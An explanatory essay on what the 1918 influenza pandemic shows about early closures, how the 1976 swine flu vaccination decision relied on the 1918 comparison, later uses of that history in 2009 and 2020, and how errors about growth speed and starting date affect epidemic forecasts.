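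Keeping the virus out is a different policy from closing theatres after it arrives. Markel and others had earlier studied seven small American communities, including a school for the blind and a naval station, which avoided deaths in the autumn wave by banning people from entering or leaving. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (2025) puts travel restrictions and quarantine before arrival in one category and school closures, gathering bans and isolation of the sick in another. Large mainland cities with busy railways could choose only from the second category, so Australia's experience is weak evidence of what Philadelphia could have achieved.

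### Speed without persistence

Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, found a larger effect on total deaths than Barro did. They extended Markel's records to more cities and had death rates for 46. They classed 18 cities as strict because these both acted faster and kept their measures in place longer than the median city. On average, the strict cities acted about a day and a half after deaths accelerated, and the other 28 acted after twelve days. By Barro's way of counting, the strict cities had 133 days of measures and the others had 56.

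The strict cities had about 50 percent lower peak mortality and 24 to 34 percent lower total mortality. These gaps hardly changed when Correia and colleagues adjusted for when influenza arrived in each city and for the city's longitude, population density, illiteracy rate, and coal use by power stations. Such adjustments can only account for differences between cities that researchers have thought of and measured.

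Speed alone had no statistically significant link with either peak or total mortality, which weakens the use of 1918 to argue simply for acting sooner. A city that closed quickly and reopened after three weeks is not in the strict group, and the study has no firm evidence that it did better than a slow one. Combining speed and persistence produces the steadiest results. Correia and colleagues say that their separate estimates for each are sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

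Barro's result and theirs conflict less than they appear to. The two groups of cities differ by 77 days of measures. Barro's estimate implies that this difference would lower total deaths by about 13 percent, with a margin of error running from a 37 percent reduction to a 10 percent increase. That range includes a reduction of 24 to 34 percent, but it also includes no reduction.

Buckles, Coleman and Price, in *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, accounted for geography by comparing cities within the same state. They used software to read digitised death certificates, which gave them daily deaths in smaller cities that earlier studies had left out. Of 39 cities in Ohio and Massachusetts, four took no measures in the autumn of 1918: Waltham, Fitchburg and Pittsfield in Massachusetts, and Hamilton in Ohio. They compared each of the four with a synthetic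 control, a weighted average of other cities in the same state, with weights chosen to match the city's population and its death rates from January to August.

Peak death rates in the four cities were 126, 107, 97 and 19 percent higher than in their synthetic controls. For Fitchburg and Hamilton, some of the deaths that the controls avoided at first came later. In Waltham and Pittsfield, daily death rates stayed at or above those of the controls for 90 days, so there was no sign that the controls had merely postponed deaths. Four cities are a small sample, and their officials may have done nothing for reasons that also affected deaths, such as a weak health department. But distance from Boston cannot easily explain a gap between neighbouring Massachusetts towns.

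### What New York and Chicago actually did

All the large comparisons since 2007 draw on Markel's dates, but the historian John Barry thinks some of those dates are wrong. Markel and colleagues listed New York as the quickest of their 43 cities to act, ordering isolation and quarantine eleven days before deaths accelerated. It also had the lowest death rate on the Eastern seaboard. Barry (2007) argues in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* that the quarantine never took place.

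Barry traces the claim that New York imposed a quarantine to one man, the health commissioner Royal Copeland, who owed his job to the city's political machine and had reason to look decisive because neighbouring Jersey City had just imposed one. No quarantine appears in the health department's weekly, monthly or annual reports, though they are detailed enough to include the number of laboratory flasks washed. The official in charge of quarantines did not mention one either when he described the department's measures to the city's doctors. Barry had reported the quarantine as fact in his book and changed his mind after reading these records.

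Markel's team listed Chicago as acting two days before deaths accelerated. According to Barry, the health department's report records only a state ban on public funerals and an order for teachers to inspect their pupils that day. Chicago closed its theatres and dance halls three weeks later, when daily deaths were at their highest, and never closed its schools.

In reply, Markel's team cited newspaper reports that the city had quarantined three New Yorkers and the passengers of arriving ships. DGMQ's *1918 Pandemic Flu Analysis*, a commentary from the CDC division responsible for quarantine, adds that people in 1918 often used "isolation" and "quarantine" interchangeably, and that nobody can now measure how well the public complied in any of the 43 cities. Barry has the stronger case on New York, because the newspaper reports rest on what Copeland told reporters, and it is hard to see why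 such thorough records would omit the quarantines if they had happened.

The correction makes little difference to the averages, however. Barro recalculated his results with no quarantine in New York, and they barely changed. If New York and Chicago both move from Markel's faster half to the slower half, the median total stays at 451 in the faster cities and falls from 580 to 567 in the slower ones, so the gap narrows from 22 to 20 percent. There may be similar errors for other cities, since Barry checked only these two and both turned out to be doubtful.

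Barry suggests that New York and Chicago had relatively low death rates because influenza in the spring had already made some residents immune. This is plausible for those two cities, but Markel and colleagues and Barro each looked for a link between spring and autumn deaths across all the cities they studied and found none.

Even with perfect dates, we would know only what officials ordered, not what people did. Michael Osterholm, who directed the Minnesota centre, told CIDRAP News in 2007 that people often don't follow official advice, and that the details of how they behaved in 1918 are lost for good. Hatchett answered that the outcome matters more than whether orders or private caution produced it. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to announce a closure, if the announcement itself makes people careful, but it is less helpful if residents are already staying at home.

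### The economy

Barro and the epidemiologists studied deaths, while Correia and colleagues also studied the economic effects of the measures. They found that cities with stricter measures in 1918 did no worse economically, and perhaps better. They first published their findings in March 2020, while governments were closing businesses because of Covid-19.

For the short term they used *Bradstreet's*, a trade journal that published weekly summaries of business conditions in each city. They turned the summaries for 27 cities into an index from 0, where every report described disrupted trade, to 100, where none did. Between September 1918 and February 1919 the index fell by 41 points in the strict cities and 52 in the others. After adjustment for differences between the cities, the strict ones did about 5 points worse, with a margin of error from 15 points worse to 5 points better. That range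 excludes a very large loss but not a modest one.

In the census of manufacturing, factory employment grew 18 percent more in the strict cities than in the others from 1914 to 1919. The economists Andrew Lilley, Matthew Lilley and Gianluca Rinaldi objected in April 2020 that the strict cities had already been growing faster before the pandemic. Once they allowed for this earlier growth, the estimated effect of the measures was close to zero, but too uncertain to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

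In the 2022 version, Correia and colleagues acknowledge that the strict cities, many of them in the West, such as Los Angeles and Seattle, grew faster from 1904 to 1909. When they adjusted for population in 1900 and 1910, among other things, the strict cities' advantage in 1919 fell from 18 to 10 percent, with a margin of error from 1 percent worse to 20 percent better. Because the manufacturing census has no figures for 1915 to 1918, they also looked at bank assets, and found no sign that the strict cities had been pulling ahead between 1910 and 1917. That answers part of the objection. The remaining finding, that the measures did no large damage to local industry, is weaker than the paper's title and weaker still than the idea that closures helped the economy.

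Newspapers of the time help explain why the cost was low. Theatre owners in San Francisco told the board of health that frightened customers were already staying away, with takings at one theatre down 40 percent, and some owners supported a closure. Workers in the closed trades still suffered heavy losses. In Salt Lake City, a labour union reported that 1,000 people, including 300 musicians, were out of work for nine weeks.

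### How strong the link is

| Study | Cities | Peak deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch | 17 | about 50% lower with early measures | about 20% lower, imprecise |
| Bootsma and Ferguson | 16 | not the main estimate | 10–30% lower in the most successful cities |
| Markel and colleagues | 43 | 46% lower in the faster half | 22% lower in the faster half |
| Barro | 45 | clearly lower relative to the average week | about 8% lower for 47 more days of measures, not distinguishable from zero |
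| Correia and colleagues | 46 | about 50% lower with fast and lasting measures | 24–34% lower |
| Buckles and colleagues | 4, against 35 others | 19–126% higher without measures | some avoided deaths came later in two of the four |

The six studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be. Still, we can say with some confidence that American cities that acted early and kept their measures in place had lower peaks, often by about half. The death certificates from Ohio and Massachusetts are the best evidence that the measures caused this difference, because they are new data and allow comparisons between cities in the same state.

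Acting earlier probably reduced total deaths. A reduction of 10 to 30 percent is consistent with most estimates and below the simple model's 39 percent ceiling, but Barro's results are also consistent with no reduction. The evidence for acting early alone is weaker than the evidence for acting early and keeping measures in place.

The Mütter Museum's researchers counted about 17,500 deaths in Philadelphia. A reduction of 10 to 30 percent would have meant roughly 1,750 to 5,250 fewer deaths. Simply applying St. Louis's death rate to Philadelphia would give an estimate of about 9,000 fewer.

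## How to test a comparison with 1918

Early action probably saved lives in 1918, but that is a reason to act early against a present threat only if the threat resembles 1918 in the ways that matter. In 1976 the United States government based a national vaccination programme on such a resemblance, after a strain of influenza related to the 1918 virus was found at an army camp. No pandemic followed. More than 40 million Americans were vaccinated, and several hundred of them developed a rare paralysis.

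Early in 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, to find out how the decision had been made. They reconstructed it from interviews and official files in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later used the case in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which gives officials some simple checks to run before they rely on a historical comparison.

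### Fort Dix

In January 1976 several thousand recruits arrived at Fort Dix, a training camp in New Jersey, and many soon fell ill. A nineteen-year-old who had refused to go to hospital collapsed and died on an overnight march. New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the camp's senior doctor that influenza was behind the outbreak. The state laboratory found that winter's usual strain, Victoria, in several samples but could not identify the virus in others. By 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta had found swine influenza in four men, including the one who died.

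Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, had gone on infecting people for about a decade, and had since lived only in pigs. People under 50 would therefore have no antibodies from an earlier infection. Both of the virus's surface proteins also differed from those of the circulating strain, and leading experts assumed such a change always led to a pandemic.

Investigators confirmed thirteen cases at the camp, one of them fatal. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. David Sencer, then director of the CDC, and Donald Millar, who managed the vaccination programme, give a figure of more than 200 in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). On either estimate, the virus had passed from person to person. But the Victoria strain had become dominant within Fort Dix, Goldfield found no swine influenza among civilians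 near the camp, the Army found none at other camps, and the World Health Organization learned of none abroad.

### How a possibility became a forecast

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the CDC to advise on vaccines for the next winter. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they gave these figures to Neustadt and Fineberg only afterwards and nobody mentioned them at the meeting. Few expected the virus to be severe, and they thought antibiotics would limit deaths. They still agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to give it. Reuel Stallones, who ran a school of public health in Texas, summed up the mood: "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice."

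Three days later Sencer finished a memorandum that recommended vaccinating all 213 million Americans within three months. In it he described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza and set out four options. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, he had written three of them for the reader to reject. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, discussed the memorandum with his staff, who began telling family stories about 1918. That morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it killing a million Americans. He had apparently doubled the 1918 toll of half a million because the population had doubled.

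Within five days, a chance of 2 to 20 percent was being treated as a certainty, and a pandemic of unknown severity as a second 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some committee members would have applied their private odds separately to spread and to severity. The chance of a severe pandemic would then have been 1 in 2,500 if both odds were 2 percent, or 1 in 25 if both were 20 percent.

President Ford heard the proposal on 22 March, and his advisers told him that a pandemic was possible but its probability unknown. Mathews had also sent him Alfred Crosby's new book about 1918. Two days later Ford gathered scientists at the White House and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and nobody spoke, though one person there later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, with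 the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him.

Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers. Congress solved that problem only in August, after a mysterious disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine influenza looked like a possible cause. Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The deaths were coincidental. The CDC had expected such deaths but had not warned the public about them.

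In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death. More cases followed, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Early estimates suggested the syndrome was eleven times as common in vaccinated people as in unvaccinated people. The risk of the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death 1 in 2 million, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. History News Network reports 500 cases and more than 30 deaths. That autumn doctors found only one case of swine influenza in the country that they could not trace directly to pigs.

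### Was vaccinating everyone a mistake?

A pandemic with a 10 percent chance of arriving will not arrive nine times out of ten, so its absence does not prove that the decision was wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg criticize the decision on the basis of what officials knew in March. They accept that the government had good reason to start making vaccine, but in their chapter *Reflections* they conclude that it was a mistake to give it to the whole population with no more evidence of danger than anyone had in 1976.

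Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the government was right to put protecting the public first. They concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate". The direct cost of $137 million was small compared with the possible cost of a pandemic. They add that if the virus had been spreading, its danger would have been far greater than the small risk from the vaccine.

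They also blame a member of Mathews's staff for the emphasis on 1918, and write that the CDC had deliberately played it down in favour of the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. That is hard to accept, because the second fact listed in Sencer's own memorandum was that the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 450,000 Americans.

Simple arithmetic partly supports Sencer on the central question. If Mathews's million deaths had a probability of 1 in 2,500, the expected toll was 400. Vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100, at the risk estimated later. That margin is thin, because antibiotics would have saved some of the million and no influenza vaccine protects everyone. If the probability was 1 in 25, the expected toll was 40,000, and vaccination would have been far better than doing nothing.

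Officials could also have made the vaccine and stored it. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, was the committee's chief advocate of waiting. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million people. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because a shot takes two weeks to give protection, while infection causes illness within days, and because air travel could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready.

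Sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Suppose 500 people were infected when the alarm sounded, as at Fort Dix, and infections doubled every five days, roughly the pace in an ordinary town in 1918. After two months, about 2 million people would have caught the virus. Two weeks later, when the last people vaccinated had gained protection, about 14 million would have caught it, or 7 percent of the population. At that pace, a stockpile of vaccine would have protected most people in time. If infections had doubled every three days, as in the army camps, the virus would have run out of people to infect before the two months were over.

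Two months was also optimistic. In its best week the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people, a pace that would have covered about 55 million in that time. Fear of a visible epidemic would have brought people in faster, but to reach everyone, clinics would still have had to vaccinate at several times the pace of that best week. Alexander accepted that a first wave might do some harm, but argued that a stockpiled vaccine could still blunt the later ones.

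### What was known, unclear and presumed

Neustadt and May wanted to slow what War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes, in their phrase, as the "plunge toward action". Their method begins with the present. An outline of the method from NASA has officials define the situation and their own aims, and separate what is known from what is unclear and what is merely presumed, before they turn to any comparison. The order matters because a vivid precedent tends to fill gaps in knowledge. On 10 March 1976 the list might have looked like this:

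| | Swine influenza, 10 March 1976 |
|---|---|
| Known | Thirteen cases, one fatal, at one camp; spread from person to person there; no sign of spread elsewhere; few people under 50 with antibodies |
| Unclear | Whether the virus had died out or was spreading unnoticed; how dangerous it was |
| Presumed | A new strain always brings a pandemic; one dose would protect adults and children alike; the government had to decide on vaccination as soon as it decided on manufacture |

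Scientists believed that a new strain always brings a pandemic because of the few pandemics they had observed, but the new strain of 1976 did not cause one. Children turned out to need two doses, and there was enough of the right vaccine for only one child in twelve.

The presumption about timing did the most damage. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters that fertilised them, so the government had about two weeks to order it, but that deadline did not apply to vaccinating people. Sencer's memorandum presented the two decisions as a single "go or no go" choice. Paul O'Neill, Ford's deputy budget director, recalled that the White House saw no reason to "decide twice".

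### Likenesses and differences

The next check is to write down how the two cases are alike and how they differ.

| | 1918 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | A swine-type virus, according to the experts of 1976 | A related swine-type virus |
| Spread by spring | Army camps in the United States, and Europe | One army camp |
| Early growth | Cases quintupled in a week at Camp Funston | Another strain displaced the virus within weeks |
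| Medicine | No influenza vaccine, no antibiotics | A vaccine within months, and antibiotics for pneumonia |
| Travel | Ships and trains | Aircraft |

Officials in 1976 concentrated on the top row, which says little about how many people would die. According to the experts, swine-type viruses had infected people throughout the 1920s without a second catastrophe. The Fort Dix virus was therefore as closely related to the mild influenza of 1925 as to the deadly influenza of 1918, and no laboratory test could show which it would resemble. Most of the other rows counted against a repeat of 1918. Air travel counted in favour of one, and the case against a stockpile was based on it.

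Sencer and Millar also argue that a quiet spring in 1976 proved nothing, because after the spring 1918 outbreak at Fort Riley, the Kansas post that included Camp Funston, widespread influenza did not appear until late summer. Alexander had used the same history in April 1976 to argue for delay, because there had been a long warning in 1918 before the first severe wave. This history supports his argument better. By March 1918 the virus had reached Europe, where it caused a mild wave, but in the spring and summer of 1976 nobody could find swine influenza spreading between people anywhere.

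A precedent also misled doctors in 1918, but in the other direction. As late as July that year, some English physicians described the new influenza as identical to that of 1889, according to The BMJ's *The covid-19 pandemic one year on* (2021). The National Endowment for the Humanities says that American officials also looked to the epidemic of 1890 for guidance and drew the wrong lessons. Like Mathews in 1976, they judged how deadly the new disease would be from an earlier one that resembled it.

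### Alexander's question

At the March meeting, Alexander asked what would change the plan. Harold Schmeck of the *New York Times*, who was there, remembered him asking at what point in the progress of the preparations and the disease they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Alexander was mild and made no speeches, and other members barely remembered the point.

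Neustadt and May named the check after him. In a passage from Gina Kolata's book *Flu*, reprinted on the blog Thingfinder (2024), they argue that pursuing the question would have led to others about side effects, stockpiling, and severity as distinct from spread. They also recommend making experts state odds. If the experts hesitate, the official can ask whether they would stand by while he told the press that the odds were X, and then try Y. Two experts who give different numbers have to explain why. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to state odds.

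In April Alexander answered his own question in a letter to Sencer. He proposed caution if there was no further evidence of significant swine influenza outbreaks by September. If they occurred in America or in the southern hemisphere, where winter would come first, there would be no case for waiting. This is a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets off a planned action. Adopting it while the factories were working would have had no downside. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a similar trigger, a second outbreak of a given size.

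Without a trigger, Ford had no way to learn from the months that followed. In July he asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By late July nobody had reported a new case anywhere for six months, and most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week. But nobody had estimated the probability, so there was no estimate to lower. Ford decided to continue.

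Neustadt and Fineberg write that, since scientists could not predict how deadly a strain would be, a government that waits for proof as its trigger has to accept that "somewhere in the world, some people have to die". Sencer was unwilling to accept this. A colleague had warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

### Bird flu and the pandemic of 2009

By late 2004 many experts feared a catastrophic pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, according to the *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index*, a guide to one risk adviser's writings. In July 2005 a *New York Times* editorial noted that 37 years had passed since the last pandemic and said another might be due. The newspaper had printed a similar argument from pandemic cycles in February 1976. In October 2005 the public health blog Effect Measure recounted the swine flu programme, including the reasoning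 that a possible repeat of 1918 was grave enough to justify vaccinating everyone.

Federal planners took 1918 as a warning of how bad a pandemic could be, and drew on 1976 when considering how to make decisions. History News Network reports that a 2004 draft of the government's pandemic plan listed as lessons from the swine flu programme that officials should make clear what they do not know and re-evaluate a programme periodically. Federal officials also said that this time they would not use the vaccine until there were signs that a pandemic was under way. Alexander had wanted much the same in 1976, though he had also given a date and said where to look for signs. H5N1 had not caused a pandemic by October 2014.

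The pandemic that did arrive, in 2009, came from a different virus, an H1N1 strain also called swine flu. In *From 1918 to 1976 to Today* (2009), the bioethicist Summer Johnson asked whether 2009 would be more like 1918, 1976 or something in between. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) said that the president's advisers, like those in 1976, risked either neglecting their duty or giving people a treatment they might not need.

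The virus was clearly spreading by then, so a trigger based on spread alone would have released the vaccine, but the severity of the disease was still uncertain. History News Network's *The First Swine Flu Epidemic* reported 52,160 confirmed cases worldwide and 231 deaths, 87 of them in the United States. It called the American deaths mostly incidental because influenza kills 30,000 or more Americans a year. But that compares the first weeks of a new epidemic with a full year of an established disease. If the count of 87 doubled every week, it would pass 30,000 in about two months. The pandemic turned out to be far milder than 1918, but the early count could not have shown that.

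On Effect Measure, the blogger revere compared several past pandemics. In 1918, and in Britain in 1968, a mild first wave came before a severe one, and in 1957 the waves continued over several winters. Health authorities might therefore have time to prepare for later waves, as Alexander had thought. In Fillion's *Maclean's Interview*, the epidemiologist Philip Alcabes warned against too much preparedness, calling the 1976 programme a fiasco in which officials had "jumped far ahead of the facts".

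### Covid-19 and the historians

In 2020 both supporters and critics of closures argued from history. Supporters, such as Redlener, cited Philadelphia and St. Louis. Critics preferred the mostly forgotten influenza pandemic of 1968, which killed between one and four million people worldwide. Either choice of precedent largely determined the conclusion before anyone had looked at the new disease.

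Several historians objected to the demand for lessons from past epidemics. Nolte (2020), in *Forum COVID-19*, noted that the public was used to hearing the history of epidemics as a story of progress that ended with bacteriology, and now expected instructions from the pandemic of 1918. Armus (2023), in *When the present can help refine interpretations of the past*, complained of improvised and apocalyptic commentary by people who knew little about past epidemics and could not tolerate uncertainty. In The Lancet, Robert Peckham's *COVID-19 and the anti-lessons of history* pointed to circumstances of early 2020 that a list of earlier epidemics would have left out, such as the protests in Hong Kong and a trade war that was already hurting the Chinese economy.

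Honigsbaum (2021), in *Imagining pandemics now, and then*, blames part of Britain's poor response to Covid-19 on models based on influenza. The charge is serious because a plan designed for one disease can carry its assumptions over to another without anyone listing them. But Honigsbaum also compares 2020 with 1918 himself, arguing that British medical attitudes in 2020 mirrored those of English doctors in 1918. He objects to a poor use of the precedent, and recommends a longer view that includes the history of quarantine.

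Neustadt and May's second check can separate better uses of the comparison from worse ones. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) lists medical similarities between the 1918 flu and Covid-19. Both viruses mainly attack the respiratory system, can damage the heart and nerves, and sometimes leave people ill for months. These similarities are a reason to take Covid-19 seriously, but they help little in deciding whether to close a school.

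School closures and vaccines both differed between 1918 and 2020 in ways that affect the comparison. Cities in 1918 closed their schools for an average of 36 days, while most American schools that closed in March 2020 stayed closed until the summer, so the low economic cost of the 1918 measures is a poor guide to the cost of the later ones. In 1918 no effective vaccine was coming, and a city that postponed infections could prevent only some of them. In 2020 vaccines arrived before the end of the year, so people who had avoided the virus until then could get some protection before being exposed. The city studies of 1918 therefore probably understate how many lives a delay could save in 2020.

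## Telling an error about speed from an error about the starting date

In March 1976 nobody knew whether swine influenza would spread beyond Fort Dix, so an official who misjudged it made an error about its start. In March 2020 the coronavirus was already spreading in dozens of countries, and an official who misjudged it was more likely to be wrong about its speed.

### How each error grows

Suppose a forecaster uses the growth formula N(t) = N₀ · e^(r(t − s)) with the right starting date s, but believes that the growth rate is r′ when it is really r. The true number divided by the forecast is then

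e^((r − r′)(t − s))

The time t is in the exponent, so the error itself grows exponentially. Now suppose the forecaster has the right growth rate but puts the start d days too late. The ratio becomes

e^(r · d)

If only the starting date is wrong, by d days, the forecast is off by the same factor every day. With a doubling time of T days, that factor is 2^(d/T).

In the earlier example, an outbreak has 10 cases on day 0 and doubles every three days. One forecaster believes it doubles every six days. Another has the doubling time right but thinks the first 10 cases appeared on day 9.

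| Day | True number | Forecast with a six-day doubling time | Forecast with a start on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80 | 28 | 10 |
| 18 | 640 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 10,240 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 60 | 10,485,760 | 10,240 | 1,310,720 |

The speed error makes the forecast 32 times too low on day 30 and 1,024 times too low on day 60. The start error makes it 8 times too low on both days. The start error is the larger of the two for the first 18 days, and the speed error is larger after that. On a logarithmic axis, the speed error changes the slope of the forecast line, while the start error shifts the line nine days to the right and leaves its slope unchanged.

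The forecaster who misdated the start expects every milestone nine days too late, whether it is a thousand cases or a million. The one who misjudged the speed expects 10,240 cases thirty days too late, and the delay grows by three days with each further doubling.

The effect of a wrong starting date depends on how fast the outbreak grows. Nine days is three doublings for the fast outbreak, a factor of 8, but only one and a half for an outbreak that doubles every six days, a factor of 2.8. Someone who makes both errors therefore forecasts 113 cases for day 30, which is about 90 times too low. Multiplying the separate errors, 32 and 8, would overstate the combined error.

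### Why one count is not enough

A health department that learns of 64 cases today cannot tell from that count alone how fast the disease is spreading. If the outbreak began with one case, it has doubled six times. It could have started 18 days ago and doubled every three days, or 36 days ago and doubled every six. Every other doubling time also fits some starting date. A second count three days later would show which of these two outbreaks it is, because the faster one would have 128 cases and the slower one about 91.

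Real counts are harder to interpret because the share of cases that doctors detect can change from one count to the next. If that share rose by 41 percent, a count of 91 would become 128, and the slow outbreak would look like the fast one. Several counts made the same way over a week or two are much more reliable than two counts.

Even perfect case counts cannot establish the starting date on their own. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that began with one case 18 days ago and one that began with eight cases nine days ago both have 64 cases today, and they will have the same number on every later day. Calculating the starting date from the counts therefore requires an assumption about how many people were infected at the beginning. That assumption matters little for a forecast but a great deal for finding out where a disease came from.

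In Wuhan, for example, going from one case to the roughly 12,000 that Pueyo estimated for 22 January 2020 takes 13.6 doublings. The epidemic would have begun around 12 December 2019 if cases doubled every three days, and around 2 November if they doubled every six. Doctors there raised the alarm about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia at the end of December. By then about 75 people would have fallen ill on the faster assumption and about 950 on the slower one. Underestimating how fast a virus spreads can therefore lead someone to date its start too early.

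### When the 1918 pandemic began

Researchers still disagree about when the 1918 pandemic started. Worobey, Cox and Gill (2019), in *The origins of the great pandemic*, weigh three proposals. The historian John Barry favours rural Kansas, where Dr Loring Miner reported unusually dangerous influenza early in 1918, a few weeks before the outbreak at Camp Funston. Others point to the British army's hospitals at Étaples in northern France, where "purulent bronchitis" killed soldiers and turned their faces blue in the winter of 1916–17. A third group points to northern China, which had epidemics of lung disease in several winters up to 1917–18 and sent tens of thousands of labourers across Canada to France.

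The proposal that the pandemic began in China is weak, because Chinese labourers in France fell ill later than other people in the same places. The proposal that it began in Kansas conflicts with evidence from New York, where influenza was already killing unusual numbers of young adults in February 1918. Such deaths were characteristic of the 1918 virus, so the March outbreak at Camp Funston was not its first large one. Genetic comparisons suggest that the virus took its final form around 1915, probably in North America. Worobey and his co-authors think the chance that any doctor recorded the true place of origin at the time "must be close to zero".

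One of those co-authors, Douglas Gill, has since made a stronger case for France. In *The ‘Spanish’ influenza pandemic*, Gill and Oxford (2026) examined army records of soldiers with surnames from A to H who died of disease between October 1916 and May 1917. Of the 154 deaths at Rouen with a known cause, they classed 63 as the kind of respiratory death that doctors at Étaples, a hundred miles away, would have called purulent bronchitis. At Étaples they classed 50 of 94 that way. The Rouen deaths peaked in the weeks beginning 31 December and 18 February and fell to zero by May. They also suggest how the disease could have reached New York. More than 350 American volunteers had gone to work at a Harvard-run hospital in Étaples by the end of May 1917, and unlike British staff they could go home after six months.

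The records show that soldiers were dying of respiratory illness in both places, but not that the 1918 virus was the cause. Respiratory deaths rise in most winters, this one was bitterly cold, and the deaths were classified from brief notes made before anyone could test for a virus. Worobey and colleagues hoped to look for viral genetic material on a few surviving microscope slides from Étaples, which would be a much better test.

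By the growth formula, a virus that doubled every five days from a single infection would reach all 1.8 billion people then alive in about five months. If the 1918 virus was infecting people in 1915 or 1916, it therefore cannot have been growing as fast as it did later. Gill and Oxford accept this. They count at most one death a day among thousands of patients, and suggest that the virus could not yet multiply in the upper airways, from which it spreads easily. Taubenberger and Morens (2006), in *1918 Influenza*, raise a similar possibility, that a poorly adapted virus was circulating from 1915 but could not yet start a pandemic. The first human infection may therefore have happened years before sustained growth began.

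The mild spring wave also makes the starting date harder to fix. A doctor who saw it fade in August had some reason to think the disease was over, and then the deadly wave began. Virus samples from spring victims show no obvious genetic difference that would explain why the autumn wave was deadlier. For people in Philadelphia that autumn, the relevant starting date was the beginning of the deadly wave.

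Gill and Oxford ask why the doctors at Étaples did not recognise an early wave, if there was one. Many physicians doubted that influenza was a distinct disease, and those who believed in it expected it to spread easily, which this illness did not. The military censor also discouraged reports of problems the army could not solve. None of these reasons involves misjudging exponential growth.

### Before growth begins

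If a process has not begun, the growth formula has no starting date to work with. The useful quantity is the chance that it will start in a given year. Call that chance p. The chance that nothing starts for y years running is (1 − p)^y, so the chance of at least one start in that time is

1 − (1 − p)^y

At 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one event is 18 percent in ten years, 40 percent in 25, and 87 percent in a hundred. The average wait is 50 years, but half of all waits are shorter than about 35, and next year is the most likely single year for the first event. If the annual chance is constant, it is still 2 percent after fifty years without an event.

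The experiments on exponential growth bias don't show whether people overestimate or underestimate p, the chance that growth starts. Participants saw or read about a series that was already growing and made errors in extending it. They weren't asked how likely a new series was to begin. The speed of a process is also separate from its chance of starting. A virus might have almost no chance of infecting a human, even if cases would double every two days once it did.

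The error also runs in the opposite direction. The cumulative chance of a pandemic flattens with time, whereas an exponential curve steepens, so someone who adds 2 percent for every year will overestimate the chance, reaching 20 percent after ten years instead of 18, and 100 percent after fifty instead of 64. Exponential growth bias matters only once a pandemic has started, or when someone has to imagine how bad one would be. It may lead people to expect too small a pandemic, but that is no reason to expect one soon.

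People also misread the timing of rare events in other ways. An event's return period is 1 divided by its yearly chance, so an event with a 1 percent chance each year has a return period of 100 years. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter of a World Bank volume, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues warn that officials may take this to mean the event is far away and put off preparing for it. A century has a 37 percent chance of containing no such event and a 26 percent chance of containing two or more. Leaders and journalists called Covid-19 a once-in-a-century pandemic largely because about a hundred years had passed since 1918, so they were inferring a frequency from a single gap.

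Other people make the opposite mistake and decide after a long quiet spell that an event must be due, as the *New York Times* did with influenza in 2005. When the events are independent, as with dice, psychologists call this the gambler's fallacy. If we are unsure how high the yearly chance is, a long quiet spell is some evidence that it is low. Madhav and colleagues offer their warning as an observation about policy makers, without experimental support, so it is weaker evidence than the laboratory work on growth.

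### The pandemic that was due

Experts can also misjudge when a pandemic starts, and in 1976 two theories encouraged them to expect one. On 13 February, the morning after the CDC's laboratory identified the Fort Dix virus, the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years. He listed 1946, 1957 and 1968, and concluded that the next was due in 1979. Other writers had extended the series back to 1929, 1918, 1900 and 1890.

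Walter Dowdle, who ran that laboratory in 1976, later refuted the theory in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006). He explains that the 1947 virus, the first in the recent series, was a changed version of one already in circulation, but an official naming scheme listed it as a separate subtype until 1980. The accepted pandemics were those of 1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968, with gaps of 28, 39 and 11 years. The next gap, to 2009, was 41 years.

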